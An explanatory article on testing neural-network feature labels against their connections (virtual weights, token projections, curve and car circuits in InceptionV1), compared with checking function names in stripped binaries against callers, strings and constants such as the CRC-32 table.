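# Checking a neural network feature label against its upstream and downstream connections

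## What a feature label claims and what its connections can show

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this research studies features, which are directions or single units in the network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input). Researchers treat each feature as one meaningful variable, such as "this text is in French", and give it a label, a short description of what it represents or does. The label is a hypothesis, usually based on the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. An analyst can also check whether the label fits the feature's upstream connections, which are the input tokens, attention heads and other features that drive it, and its downstream connections to the output and further features that it drives.

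### Features in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. It then updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their output to the vector at each position, so at any depth the vector equals the token's embedding plus everything that earlier heads and MLPs have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns it into one score, or logit, for each possible next token.

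Individual MLP neurons are hard to label because a neuron often responds to many unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. The common explanation is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model meant to separate these features. It is trained to reconstruct the activations at one place in the network as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed a related model, the transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder therefore gives a sparse approximation of the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes the activations at a single point.

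Every feature in an SAE or transcoder has two vectors. The encoder vector is the direction the feature reads. The feature's activation, or how strongly it fires, is the dot product of this vector with the incoming activations (the sum of the products of matching entries) plus a constant called the bias. In the simplest design, negative results are set to zero. The decoder vector is the direction the feature writes. The feature multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the output. The two vectors can point in different directions, so Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as the pair, while earlier work usually identified it with the decoder vector alone.

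### Writing a label from examples

The standard way to label features is to run a large body of text through the model and record where each feature fires. A person or a language model then reads the examples that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what they have in common. Language models now do most of this labelling because there are so many features. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) trained 65,536 features for each of the 16 layers of a model with only about a billion parameters, which makes more than a million labels to write. Its software scans perhaps 10 million tokens, keeps the top sequences for every feature and can turn them into a prompt for a labelling model.

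Labelling methods differ in which examples they give the labeller. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave the labelling model up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations, so that weak activations were included. A second model then predicted, from the description and a text excerpt, whether the feature fires. This scoring method comes from earlier work on single neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activations from its explanation, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that it is hard to tell whether a poor score reflects a badly written explanation or a feature with no clear meaning.

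Human labellers are slower than automatic ones but may still be better. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found their own more reliable.

### Where labels from examples go wrong

The best-known warning predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed 624,712 sentences from four collections to BERT, an early transformer from Google, and read the sentences that most activated a given neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events, or perhaps just opened with a date. In those from a collection of novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Reading any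 one of these sets alone would have led to a confident label.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set came from the top of a neuron's ranking or from a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in only 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets from random directions in the activation space, which there was no reason to think meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these results partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and nearby sentences tend to be similar, so within one collection the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of similar sentences. They studied only 25 neurons, and they also found directions along which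 a word's frequency rose or fell steadily, which suggests that some directions represent real concepts. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

SAE features are somewhat cleaner units than BERT's neurons, as intended, but the labelling problem remains. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find that automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. They propose a harder test, which checks the explanation against sentences that are similar to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. For example, if a feature fires only on the word "hereby" but is labelled "legal text", a contract without "hereby" would expose the error because it fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, whereas random sentences about cooking or football would do neither. EleutherAI, a research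 group that builds labelling tools, likewise calls randomly sampled counterexamples a weak signal of a label's precision, and looks for harder ones among features whose decoder vectors point in similar directions.

Such errors do occur. In one of the two cases in *SAEExplainer* (2026), a baseline method had labelled a feature "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were presented to showcase a rival labelling method, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are. Better evidence comes from an error analysis in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), where a model learned to describe features and a judge compared its descriptions with the existing automatic labels. Of the apparent errors, 43.5% were due to poor existing labels and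 only 27% were genuine mistakes by the new model. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) raises a different problem, that a single explanation may describe many features and so fail to tell them apart.

The problem seems to get worse as labels become more ambitious. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that other researchers' methods would have labelled "reasoning" because they fire far more on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature, such as "wait" or "let", into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features. For the features they analysed among the remainder, a language model wrote non-reasoning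 passages that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No feature met their criteria for representing reasoning itself, although the criteria were strict, requiring that a feature be unaffected by any change of wording that leaves the logic intact. Even so, the label "reasoning" went well beyond what the examples could support.

Two gaps in the evidence from activating examples explain most of these cases. The examples show when a feature fires, but not which of the things those texts share (topic, style, a single word) made it fire. They also don't show what the feature changes. Liu and Deng call labels based on such examples correlational, because even an accurate description of the contexts leaves open what would happen to the model's computation if someone switched the feature off. The usual causal test is ablation, which means switching off a feature or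 a weight during a run and observing the difference. The feature's connections are relevant to both gaps, and one can calculate many of them without running any text through the model.

### The strength of a connection

Take a transcoder feature i in an early layer and a feature j in a later one, both at the same token position. Write aᵢ for the activation of i, dᵢ for its decoder vector and eⱼ for the encoder vector of j. When i fires, it adds the vector aᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. Everything else that reaches j's layer (the embedding, the output of attention heads, the writes of other features) is also a term in that same sum. Feature j takes the dot product of eⱼ with the whole sum, and since the dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, the share due to i comes out on its own:

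contribution of i to j = aᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Dunefsky and colleagues stress that the activation aᵢ depends on the input, while the dot product dᵢ · eⱼ is the same for every input once training is over. Researchers call this dot product a virtual weight. Multiplying the two gives an attribution, which is i's contribution to j on one particular input. The contribution is added to j's total before the cut-off at zero, so a positive contribution does not guarantee that j fires.

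SAE features on either side of an MLP do not allow this split, because the earlier feature affects the later one through the MLP's nonlinear neurons, and the strength of that effect changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of finding, in an experiment on a single text, that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate some later feature. From that experiment alone, we can't tell whether English surnames would have the same effect on another text, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without affecting the later one. The transcoder removes this difficulty by replacing the MLP, but the virtual weights then belong to the replacement. The largest replacement that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of their test prompts. To test whether a connection also holds in the original model,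 they change a feature's activation there and check whether the downstream features respond as predicted.

Information also moves between positions, by way of attention heads. Two more quantities enter here. The head's output-value matrix, W_OV, is a fixed matrix that transforms whatever the head carries from one position to another. The attention score α(t, s) sets how much of position s reaches position t on the input at hand. If feature i fires at position s and feature j reads at position t, then i's contribution through that head is

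α(t, s) × aᵢ × (W_OV dᵢ · eⱼ)

The bracket is again fixed, but it now has two input-dependent factors in front of it. The formula takes the attention score as given, so it accounts for what the head carried but not for why the head attended to position s. If a feature mainly directs attention, its influence will be missing from the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happened with a prompt where the model abbreviates "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had almost no measured influence on the answer, presumably because it acted on the attention pattern.

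To build an attribution graph, researchers compute contributions of both kinds for all active features on one prompt, then keep only those that matter most for the output. The graph shows direct links as edges and indirect influence as paths through several features.

At the two ends of the network, a feature's neighbours are tokens. The input-token projection takes the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, to score how much each token directly drives the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues, who call this de-embedding, applied it to an early feature of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", endings of mostly Polish surnames. Finding this pattern didn't require reading any activating examples. The output-token projection applies the model's final normalisation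 to the feature's decoder vector and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, to score how far the feature directly raises or lowers each possible next token. Both projections cover only direct effects, which are often not enough to interpret features in the middle layers, where features tend to be more abstract. In those cases, Ameisen and colleagues also use the feature's connections to other features.

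### A calculation by hand

Vectors with three entries are enough to show the mechanism, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. In this example, feature B has the encoder vector (1, 0.5, 0) and a bias of −1. Three earlier features, A, C and D, write to the same position.

| Earlier feature | Decoder vector | Virtual weight to B | Activation on this input | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
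| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| C | (0, −0.2, 1) | 0 − 0.1 + 0 = −0.1 | 3 | −0.3 |
| D | (1.5, 0.6, 0) | 1.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

B's total is 4.0 − 0.3 − 1 = 2.7, which is above zero, so B fires at 2.7. Ablating A lowers the total to −1.3, so B does not fire. Ablating C raises B slightly, to 3.0. C is quite active but hardly affects B, because it writes mainly into the third entry, where B's encoder has a zero.

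D has the largest virtual weight of the three but does nothing on this input, and it may never do anything. If D never fires together with B's other inputs, and other features hold B below zero whenever D fires, then the weight of 1.8 has no effect on the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues found that features that never fire together on real text can still have large virtual weights between them. A weight that is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does, and exists only because features share limited space, is called an interference weight. A list of the strongest virtual weights is therefore a list of possible influences, and activations are needed to find out which ones are in use.

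### What a check can return

Suppose an analyst labels feature B "chess moves" because its top examples are all game records full of entries like "e4" and "Nf3". She then looks at the upstream features with strong connections to B. If one of them, A, is a feature for board games and the others also relate to chess, the connections are consistent with the label.

If A fires on any letter followed by a digit, and nothing upstream of B concerns chess, then B's chess label conflicts with its connections. B might respond just as well to seat numbers or paper sizes, which happened to be rare in the text that supplied the examples. But B's label could still be right, because A's label probably also came from activating examples and may have the same faults, or the connection between A and B may be idle. A useful next test is to give the model a seating plan and see whether B fires. Token projections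 are firmer evidence than connections to other labeled features, because a token needs no label.

The connections may also neither support nor weaken the label. This can happen when B's neighbours have no clear meaning, or when B receives its input by routes that the calculation leaves out, such as those that determine where a head attends.

Before calling anything a conflict, she also has to establish what the label describes. "Chess moves" may describe what triggers B, which is a claim about the encoder vector and the upstream neighbours, and she can test it by changing the text. Or it may describe what B does, which is a claim about the decoder vector, the downstream neighbours and the next tokens that B promotes. Ablation tests the second claim. As Liu and Deng note, it is not the right test for the first, because removing what a feature writes does not show what it reads. A feature can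 fire on one thing and promote another, so two different labels can both be correct. If B's output-token projection listed only punctuation marks, "chess moves" could still accurately describe when B fires.

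## Checking a function name in a stripped program against its callers and data

Reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code, also have to name parts they did not design. These parts are functions, blocks of instructions that each do one job and that the rest of the program can call. Programmers give functions names such as "open_file", but the processor finds a function by its address and does not need the name. Developers therefore often strip a finished program, which deletes the function names and the debugging information that links instructions to source lines, variables and types.

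Programs usually import common operations from shared libraries, and stripping keeps the names of these imported functions because the operating system needs them to connect the program to the library when it starts. In the stripped programs of *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (2026), a dataset of compiled software, "malloc" (which reserves memory) keeps its name, while the program's own functions appear under generated names such as "sub_401234", where the number is an address. If a developer copies the library into the program instead of importing it, stripping can remove the library's names as well. Text strings and numerical constants remain in either case because the program uses them while it runs.

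A disassembler translates machine code into readable instructions. It also records cross-references, which show where the program uses each function or piece of data. For any function, an analyst can look up its callers (the functions that call it), its callees (the functions it calls) and the strings, constants and tables it refers to. She can then test a guessed name against them, much as an interpretability researcher can test a feature label against upstream and downstream features. Imported names and strings are especially useful because, like tokens in a network, they don't have to be guessed.

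### A checksum that may be a hash

Suppose the analyst finds a function that goes through a block of data one byte at a time. At each byte it calculates

value = table[(value XOR byte) AND 0xFF] XOR (value >> 8)

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. "AND 0xFF" keeps only the last eight bits, which leaves an index between 0 and 255, and ">> 8" shifts the value eight bits to the right. She names the function "checksum", meaning a number calculated from data to detect errors. The name is a guess, since ciphers and hash functions also contain loops of shifts, XORs and table lookups.

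Next she follows the data reference to the table, which begins 0x00000000, 0x77073096, 0xEE0E612C (0x marks a hexadecimal number). A web search for these numbers leads to CRC-32, an error-detecting code used in ZIP files and PNG images. With a different table, the same instructions would calculate a different code, because the function XORs table entries into its result. For example, if the current value is 0xFFFFFFFF, the usual starting value, and the input byte is 0xFE, the last eight bits of their XOR are 0x01. The function therefore reads entry 1, counting from 0, which is 0x77073096. It XORs this with 0x00FFFFFF, the old value shifted right by eight bits, and gets 0x77F8CF69.

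The table alone doesn't show exactly which variant of CRC-32 the function computes, because some variants use the same table but start from a different value or don't invert the bits at the end. The analyst can find those details in the instructions around the loop, and she can also run the function on the text "123456789", for which standard CRC-32 gives 0xCBF43926.

She now knows what the function computes, but not what the program uses it for. One caller might read a block from a file, pass it to the function, compare the result with a number stored in the file's header, and show an error message if they differ. That supports the name "verify checksum". Another caller might pass in a user name, divide the result by the number of buckets in a table, and use the remainder to choose a bucket. Hash tables store and find entries this way, so this caller supports the name "hash key".

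The calculation is identical in both cases. If the program contained only the second caller, "checksum" would be misleading, even though the loop and the table are consistent with it. If it contained both, the best name for the function would be "crc32", and the callers' names should describe the two purposes. An analyst can identify what the function computes from its data references, but needs the callers to determine what it is for.

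### How reverse engineers use this evidence

*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2020) studied how experts do this. Of 68 people who answered a screening questionnaire, 42 had at least three years' experience and rated their own skill at 3 or more out of 5. Sixteen of these took part in interviews averaging 70 minutes. Each participant chose a program they had recently analysed and repeated the analysis while an interviewer watched and asked about their decisions. Three used practice programs because their normal work was confidential.

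The participants began with an overview of the program, then scanned promising functions, and finally ran small experiments to answer specific questions. Fifteen of the 16 participants listed strings and library calls during the overview. One participant saw a pop-up message about the limited features of a free version, then searched the disassembled program for the message's text because he expected to find the licence check nearby.

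When scanning individual functions, 15 participants used library calls and strings, and 11 used constants. Seven searched the web for constants or strings that they assumed were unique to one algorithm, as in the CRC-32 example. Constants also helped with less standard code. One participant, reading a short function in a card game line by line, noticed that it counted from 0 to 51, concluded that it handled a deck of cards, and went back to the function that had called it.

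Fewer participants (six of 16) mentioned where a piece of code fell in the program's overall flow. One identified a function as a clean-up routine because it ran after the main function. Votipka and colleagues warn that these counts include only participants who mentioned or demonstrated a practice, so the other ten may also have considered it.

Most participants also tested their guesses by running the program. Thirteen ran it under conditions they chose, and 12 used a debugger, which can pause a program and show its memory. One participant suspected that a piece of malware used the encryption algorithm Blowfish. He compared the code with an open-source version of Blowfish, then ran both on a file of zeros to find out whether the malware's author had modified the algorithm.

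The study describes how experts work, but it does not measure how often their names are right or how much checking the callers improves them. Researchers who work on automatic naming can measure both, because they can strip a program whose names they know and compare the predictions with the originals.

### What calling context adds to automatic naming

Studies of automatic naming usually give credit for individual words in a name. *SymLM* (Jin, Pei and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that two developers choose the same name for a function only 6.9% of the time. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of the original words that the system recovers. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100 but come from different datasets, so they can be compared only within a study.

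David, Alon and Yahav (2019) tested the evidence from callees in *Neural Reverse Engineering of Stripped Binaries using Augmented Control Flow Graphs*. Their system, NERO, represents a function by the calls it makes, in the order they can run, along with what is known about their arguments. For example, a call to "connect", which opens a network connection, becomes connect(RET, ARG, 16). The first argument is the result of an earlier call, the second comes from the function's caller, and the third is the number 16.

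The best version of NERO scored 45.53 on 4,809 functions from software packages kept out of training, while a model that read the plain assembly code scored 21.72. These two systems differ in more than their use of calls, so the ablations are more informative. NERO's score fell to 37.91 without the argument values, and to 38.83 with the argument values kept but the names of imported functions hidden. Both kinds of information help, but readable callee names are not always necessary. NERO scored 47.84 on the roughly 15% of functions that called only the program's own functions, whose names were gone. David and colleagues attribute this score to the small size of those functions.

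NERO's mistakes fit the distinction between what a function computes and what it is for. It predicted "get_list_item" for a typing tutor's "get_best_speed" function, and "parse_tree" for "ftp_parse_winnt_ls", which reads Windows directory listings from a file server. David and colleagues attribute such errors to a lack of application-specific words in the training data, but we would also expect them from a system that uses a function's callees and not its callers.

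SymLM uses both. It combines a representation of the function's own instructions with representations of the callers and callees that are linked to it most often. Jin and colleagues trained and tested it on 1.4 million functions from 27 open-source projects. Adding the callers and callees raised the F1 score from 59.6 to 64.3, a relative gain of 7.9%. (Their text lists the two scores in the opposite order, but the stated gain fits only this reading.)

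This is the most direct measurement of what calling context contributes, and the gain is modest. The measurement also doesn't separate the effects of callers and callees. The training and test programs came from the same projects, and SymLM did much worse on programs from projects it had not encountered. In *Beyond Classification*, Jiang, Jin and Lin (2025) attribute this common weakness to earlier systems choosing words from a fixed vocabulary, and use a language model to generate names instead.

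Context can also help choose between candidate names. GenNm, the system in *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023), names variables rather than functions. In one example, it proposes "message", "packet", "buffer" and "buff" for a variable. It then follows the data to a second variable and on to a callee's argument that it has named "ip_hdr", short for the header of an internet packet. GenNm selects "packet" because it fits these neighbours best. The paper attributes the system's good results mainly to training with calling context.

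General-purpose language models do poorly at this task. In *REBENCH* (2026), openly available models such as CodeLlama and Qwen3 had F1 scores of roughly 5 to 20 on function names in stripped programs. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more surrounding code would help three such models. It used 51 recent Java projects in which a tool had replaced the original names with short, meaningless ones. The models had to name the classes, methods (Java's term for functions) and fields that appear inside a given method. This task is related to naming functions in a stripped program but not the same, because Java code keeps more of its structure. The table shows how often the models recovered the exact original name as the researchers added more code.

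| Code given to the model | DeepSeek | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method alone | 9.86% | 5.67% | 4.63% |
| Plus an outline of its class | 13.50% | 7.49% | 6.32% |
| Plus the full code of its class | 15.77% | 8.35% | 6.47% |
| Plus direct callers and callees | 16.42% | 8.42% | 6.46% |

Most of the improvement came from including the class, a group of related methods and data. Adding callers and callees at the end helped very little, which suggests that those outside the class gave these models little usable information they didn't already have. Callers may still be informative, since the full class may already include some of them.

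More context also made DeepSeek worse at picking out which names the tool had replaced. Giving it the full class lowered its F1 score by 16 to 20 points compared with the method alone, and adding the callers and callees recovered only 4 to 7 of those points. Queyrut and colleagues suspect that irrelevant code interferes with the task but did not establish the cause.

### When cross-references mislead

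If the disassembler lists no callers for a function, the function may be dead code that never runs, or other code may call it indirectly, through an address that the program calculates or looks up at run time. The disassembler often can't tell where an indirect call leads, and NERO records the target of such a call as "UNKNOWN". Malware authors exploit this limitation. One of Votipka's participants grew suspicious when he saw a call to GetProcAddress, a Windows function that looks up the addresses of other functions at run time, because malware often uses it to hide which functions it calls. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), a survey, notes that naming systems such as SymLM depend on accurately recovered calling context.

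The references that do appear may also mislead. A call inside dead code looks the same in the list as a call that runs every second. A malware author could also waste an analyst's time by adding a reference to the CRC-32 table in a branch that the program never takes. Jin and colleagues tested SymLM on programs with similar false branches, and its F1 score fell from 80.6 to 75.7. Calls or data references chosen to suggest a wrong name might lower the score further, but they did not test those.

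Even accurate cross-references may be of little use for checking a name, because functions that copy memory or report errors can have hundreds of callers with nothing in common. One of Votipka's participants avoids any function with 100 cross-references because it is probably something like an error check that the compiler added. Having many unrelated callers is still evidence against a narrow name. If the whole program calls a function, "verify licence" is unlikely to be right.

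A different problem arises when the neighbours' names are also guesses. The malware-analysis system in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) starts with functions that call nothing else and works up to their callers. A language model receives each caller's code, the recovered names of its callees and summaries of what they do. When functions call one another in a cycle, the system uses placeholder summaries and returns to them later.

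Suppose such a system names the CRC-32 function "decrypt_block". It might then name the function that compares the result with a stored number "check_decryption", and that function's caller "open_encrypted_file". The three names would agree only because the last two were based on the first mistake. GenNm carries a similar risk because it favours names that fit their neighbours, as does any method that labels features from the labels of other features. The design of these systems shows how an error could spread, but not how often it does. An analyst can limit the risk by relying first on imported names, strings and known constants, and by returning to them when a whole group of names seems doubtful.

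### Where the comparison with networks holds and fails

The same reasoning applies to programs and networks because a function name, like a feature label, can fit the evidence it came from without capturing the function's purpose. Both checks are also incomplete, since a disassembler can miss indirect calls and the usual attribution calculation misses effects on attention.

The comparison fails for the connections themselves, because function calls are discrete and connections between features are not. A function either contains an instruction that calls "crc32" or it doesn't. Most pairs of functions have no such link, so even one caller can be informative. In a network, nearly every pair of features that can interact has some non-zero weight. Two layers with 65,536 features each have about 4.3 billion possible pairs, and a researcher has to choose a cut-off before checking a feature's neighbours.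 A label might seem to fit the ten strongest connections but not the next fifty.

The connections also differ in direction. A caller passes data to a function and receives the result, so it can show both what the function works on and how the program uses the result. Within a single forward pass, an upstream feature only supplies input and a downstream feature only receives output, so no single neighbour of a feature is as informative as the caller that passes in a block of a file and compares its CRC-32 value with the one in the header.

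A reverse engineer can also run the program under a debugger. She can pause it at the CRC-32 function, see which function called it, and read the arguments and result. The processor's specification defines what every instruction does, so she can work out from the code what the function will do with inputs she hasn't tried. Researchers can also run a network, record every activation, and ablate any part of it, but no specification defines what an activation of 2.7 on a given feature means.

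Functions are also more reliable units than features. The compiler produced them, and David and colleagues found that their tools misidentified the boundaries of fewer than 1% of them. But compilers sometimes copy a function into its callers, which leaves no separate function to name. A call instruction is part of the program itself, whereas a connection between two transcoder features is part of the replacement model and may be absent from the original network.

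Finally, a stripped function usually had a name that its programmer chose, and researchers who have kept that name can score a guess against it. Nobody named the network's features during training, so there is no original label to score a guess against.

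## Car and curve detectors in an image network

Modern interpretability researchers began checking labels against connections in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Zoom In* that many of its neurons detect recognisable things such as curves and cars, and that researchers can read the weights between these neurons as algorithms. Much of the field was doubtful, and some researchers believed that image networks respond mostly to texture and that seemingly meaningful neurons had been misunderstood. Olah and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, therefore gave seven arguments, three of them based on connections, for one modest label, "curve detector".

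InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The features here are single neurons, so the weights between them are the network's own, not those of a replacement model. Researchers refer to a neuron by its layer and number, so 3b:379 is neuron 379 in layer mixed3b.

### Curves or clocks

Ten neurons in the layer mixed3b respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Four of the arguments that they detect curves are based on when they fire. When researchers optimise an image to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, a method called feature visualisation, they reliably get a curve. The photographs that activate the neuron most contain curves at the expected orientation. The neuron also fires for drawn curves, but not strongly for straight lines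 or sharp corners. When researchers gradually rotate one of the photographs, the neuron stops firing as the one for the next orientation starts.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined neuron 3b:379 most closely. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at a clearly different orientation, and images without a curve, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. Activation separated the categories well, but strong activations are very rare, and most of the images he classed as curves seemed to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The team blamed this partly on labelling errors and did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects. When they weighted images by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They call this conservative because the strongest activations may matter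 even more to later layers than the weighting allows. Attribution also revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The other 45% still leaves some room for a second function.

Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so an analyst using only these examples might well have labelled it "clock". To find out what in each photograph made the neuron fire, the team calculated the attribution from every neuron in the previous layer to 3b:379, then generated an image that would excite the neurons with the largest attributions. The images showed curves, which ruled out the "clock" label.

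Photographs were more useful than drawn curves for labeling unit 4a:406. On drawn curves, it looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles, which was puzzling. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so "tilted circle" was a better label.

### Implementation and use

Olah and colleagues use one of their arguments from connections, which they call "feature implementation", to test whether a neuron's inputs could produce the behaviour in its label. The main inputs to the curve detectors in mixed3b are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each simpler detector to each later one, with one weight for every relative position. If both neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid form a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero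 or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one. Connections from simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern rotates with the preferred orientation of the mixed3b detector.

None of this involves clock hands or numerals. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the large weights that anything else makes the neuron fire, although they acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Like the behavioural tests, the connections can't exclude a rare secondary trigger, but they make a major one much less likely because it would have to reach the neuron through its input connections.

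"Feature use" is the corresponding argument about later neurons. The curve detectors feed neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which all clearly need information about curves. This seems weaker evidence than implementation, because a clock detector could also help detect circles, though it would be less useful for detecting spirals.

Researchers can test directly whether a network uses a feature by editing the network. InceptionV1 has separate neurons for dog heads that face left and right. They inhibit each other over several layers, until later neurons respond to a head facing either way. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, so the direction in that label matters to the output.

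Both arguments assume that the neighbours' labels are right. Olah says in the same talk that researchers can understand the weights only if they understand the neurons, and that his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Curve detectors are easier to check because only a few layers separate them from the image, so the team could trace their inputs back to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, which need no label.

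### Windows above wheels

A neuron in mixed4c, a later layer, responds to cars. Its inputs include neurons for windows and wheels, and *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a reader's notes on the article, adds car bodies. Windows count near the top of the neuron's grid and wheels near the bottom. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, showed this layout by generating an image for each position that matches all the input weights there together. The result was windows above wheels.

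A gallery of car photographs could not have shown that the neuron responds specifically to wheels below windows. Almost every picture of a car has wheels below windows, and most also contain shiny paint and a road. A neuron that responded to wheels anywhere, or just to glossy metal, might have much the same gallery. Olah raises a similar problem with 4b:409, whose top photographs show dog heads. It could detect snouts or a kind of fur found only on heads.

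The layout of the weights distinguishes these possibilities because it determines how the neuron should respond to pictures that are rare in the dataset. As an invented example, suppose windows at the top add 2 to the neuron's total, wheels at the bottom add 2, either one in the wrong place adds nothing, and the bias is −3. An upright car gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the neuron fires. It doesn't fire for wheels alone, which give −1, or for an upside-down car, which gives −3. The real neuron has many more inputs, but the layout of its weights also predicts a weaker response to an upside-down car, which a researcher can check with an edited photograph.

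This explanation of the car neuron still relies on the labels "window" and "wheel". *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a method for extracting such circuits automatically. It notes that a one-layer explanation only pushes the question of how the network detects cars back one layer.

### A car signal in dog neurons

Olah and colleagues found that in the layer after mixed4c, the car signal spreads over several neurons that seem to respond mainly to dogs, instead of going to another car neuron. They call this sharing of neurons superposition. They suggest that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs.

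An analyst might label one of these neurons "dog" from its top photographs and then find a strong positive weight from the car neuron. The weight might do nothing useful, or the label might be wrong. Olah and colleagues favour the explanation that the label is incomplete, describing most of what the neuron responds to but leaving out cars. The omission would also affect any label that relies on this one. If a truck detector in a later layer took input from several such neurons, an analyst who trusted their labels would conclude that dogs count as evidence for trucks.

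The car neuron in mixed4c also helps to explain the mixture. It is specific to cars and comes one layer earlier, so the network detects cars separately before it mixes them with dogs.

The check worked here because the upstream neuron had a clear meaning. It is much harder when both connected neurons respond to several different things. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and feature visualisation shows no common element among them. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them represents 25 possible links that can't be considered separately. No single label fits such neurons, and their connections are also the least useful for finding better labels.

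### Writing the weights by hand

The strongest test of the curve label was to build curve detectors from the explanation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* by setting a network's weights by hand. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) reports that the *Curve Circuits* team first sorted the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families and traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the image. In the team's account, filters for simple edges and stripes feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed the final curve detectors. The team then set the weights of a blank network to reproduce these families and the connections between them.

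The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but nobody had to choose each one separately. The neurons in a family are nearly rotated copies of one another, so a rule for one orientation also gives the weights for the others. Olah says a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons.

The team compared the two networks on the same drawn curves. The artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, and Rabiza describes the resemblance as close. This would be hard to explain if the researchers had misread the circuit, because a wrong account of a neuron, however convincing, is unlikely to produce working weights.

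The artificial detectors are less robust to changes in colour and texture than the original ones, so the explanation leaves out part of what the original weights do. They also can't show whether the original neurons have a second function, because a hand-written network contains only the functions put into it. The original neurons respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the marks around a clock face. *Curve Detectors* offers several explanations for this, including that it is a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector, but doesn't settle on one.

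### Obstacles to reading hidden-layer weights

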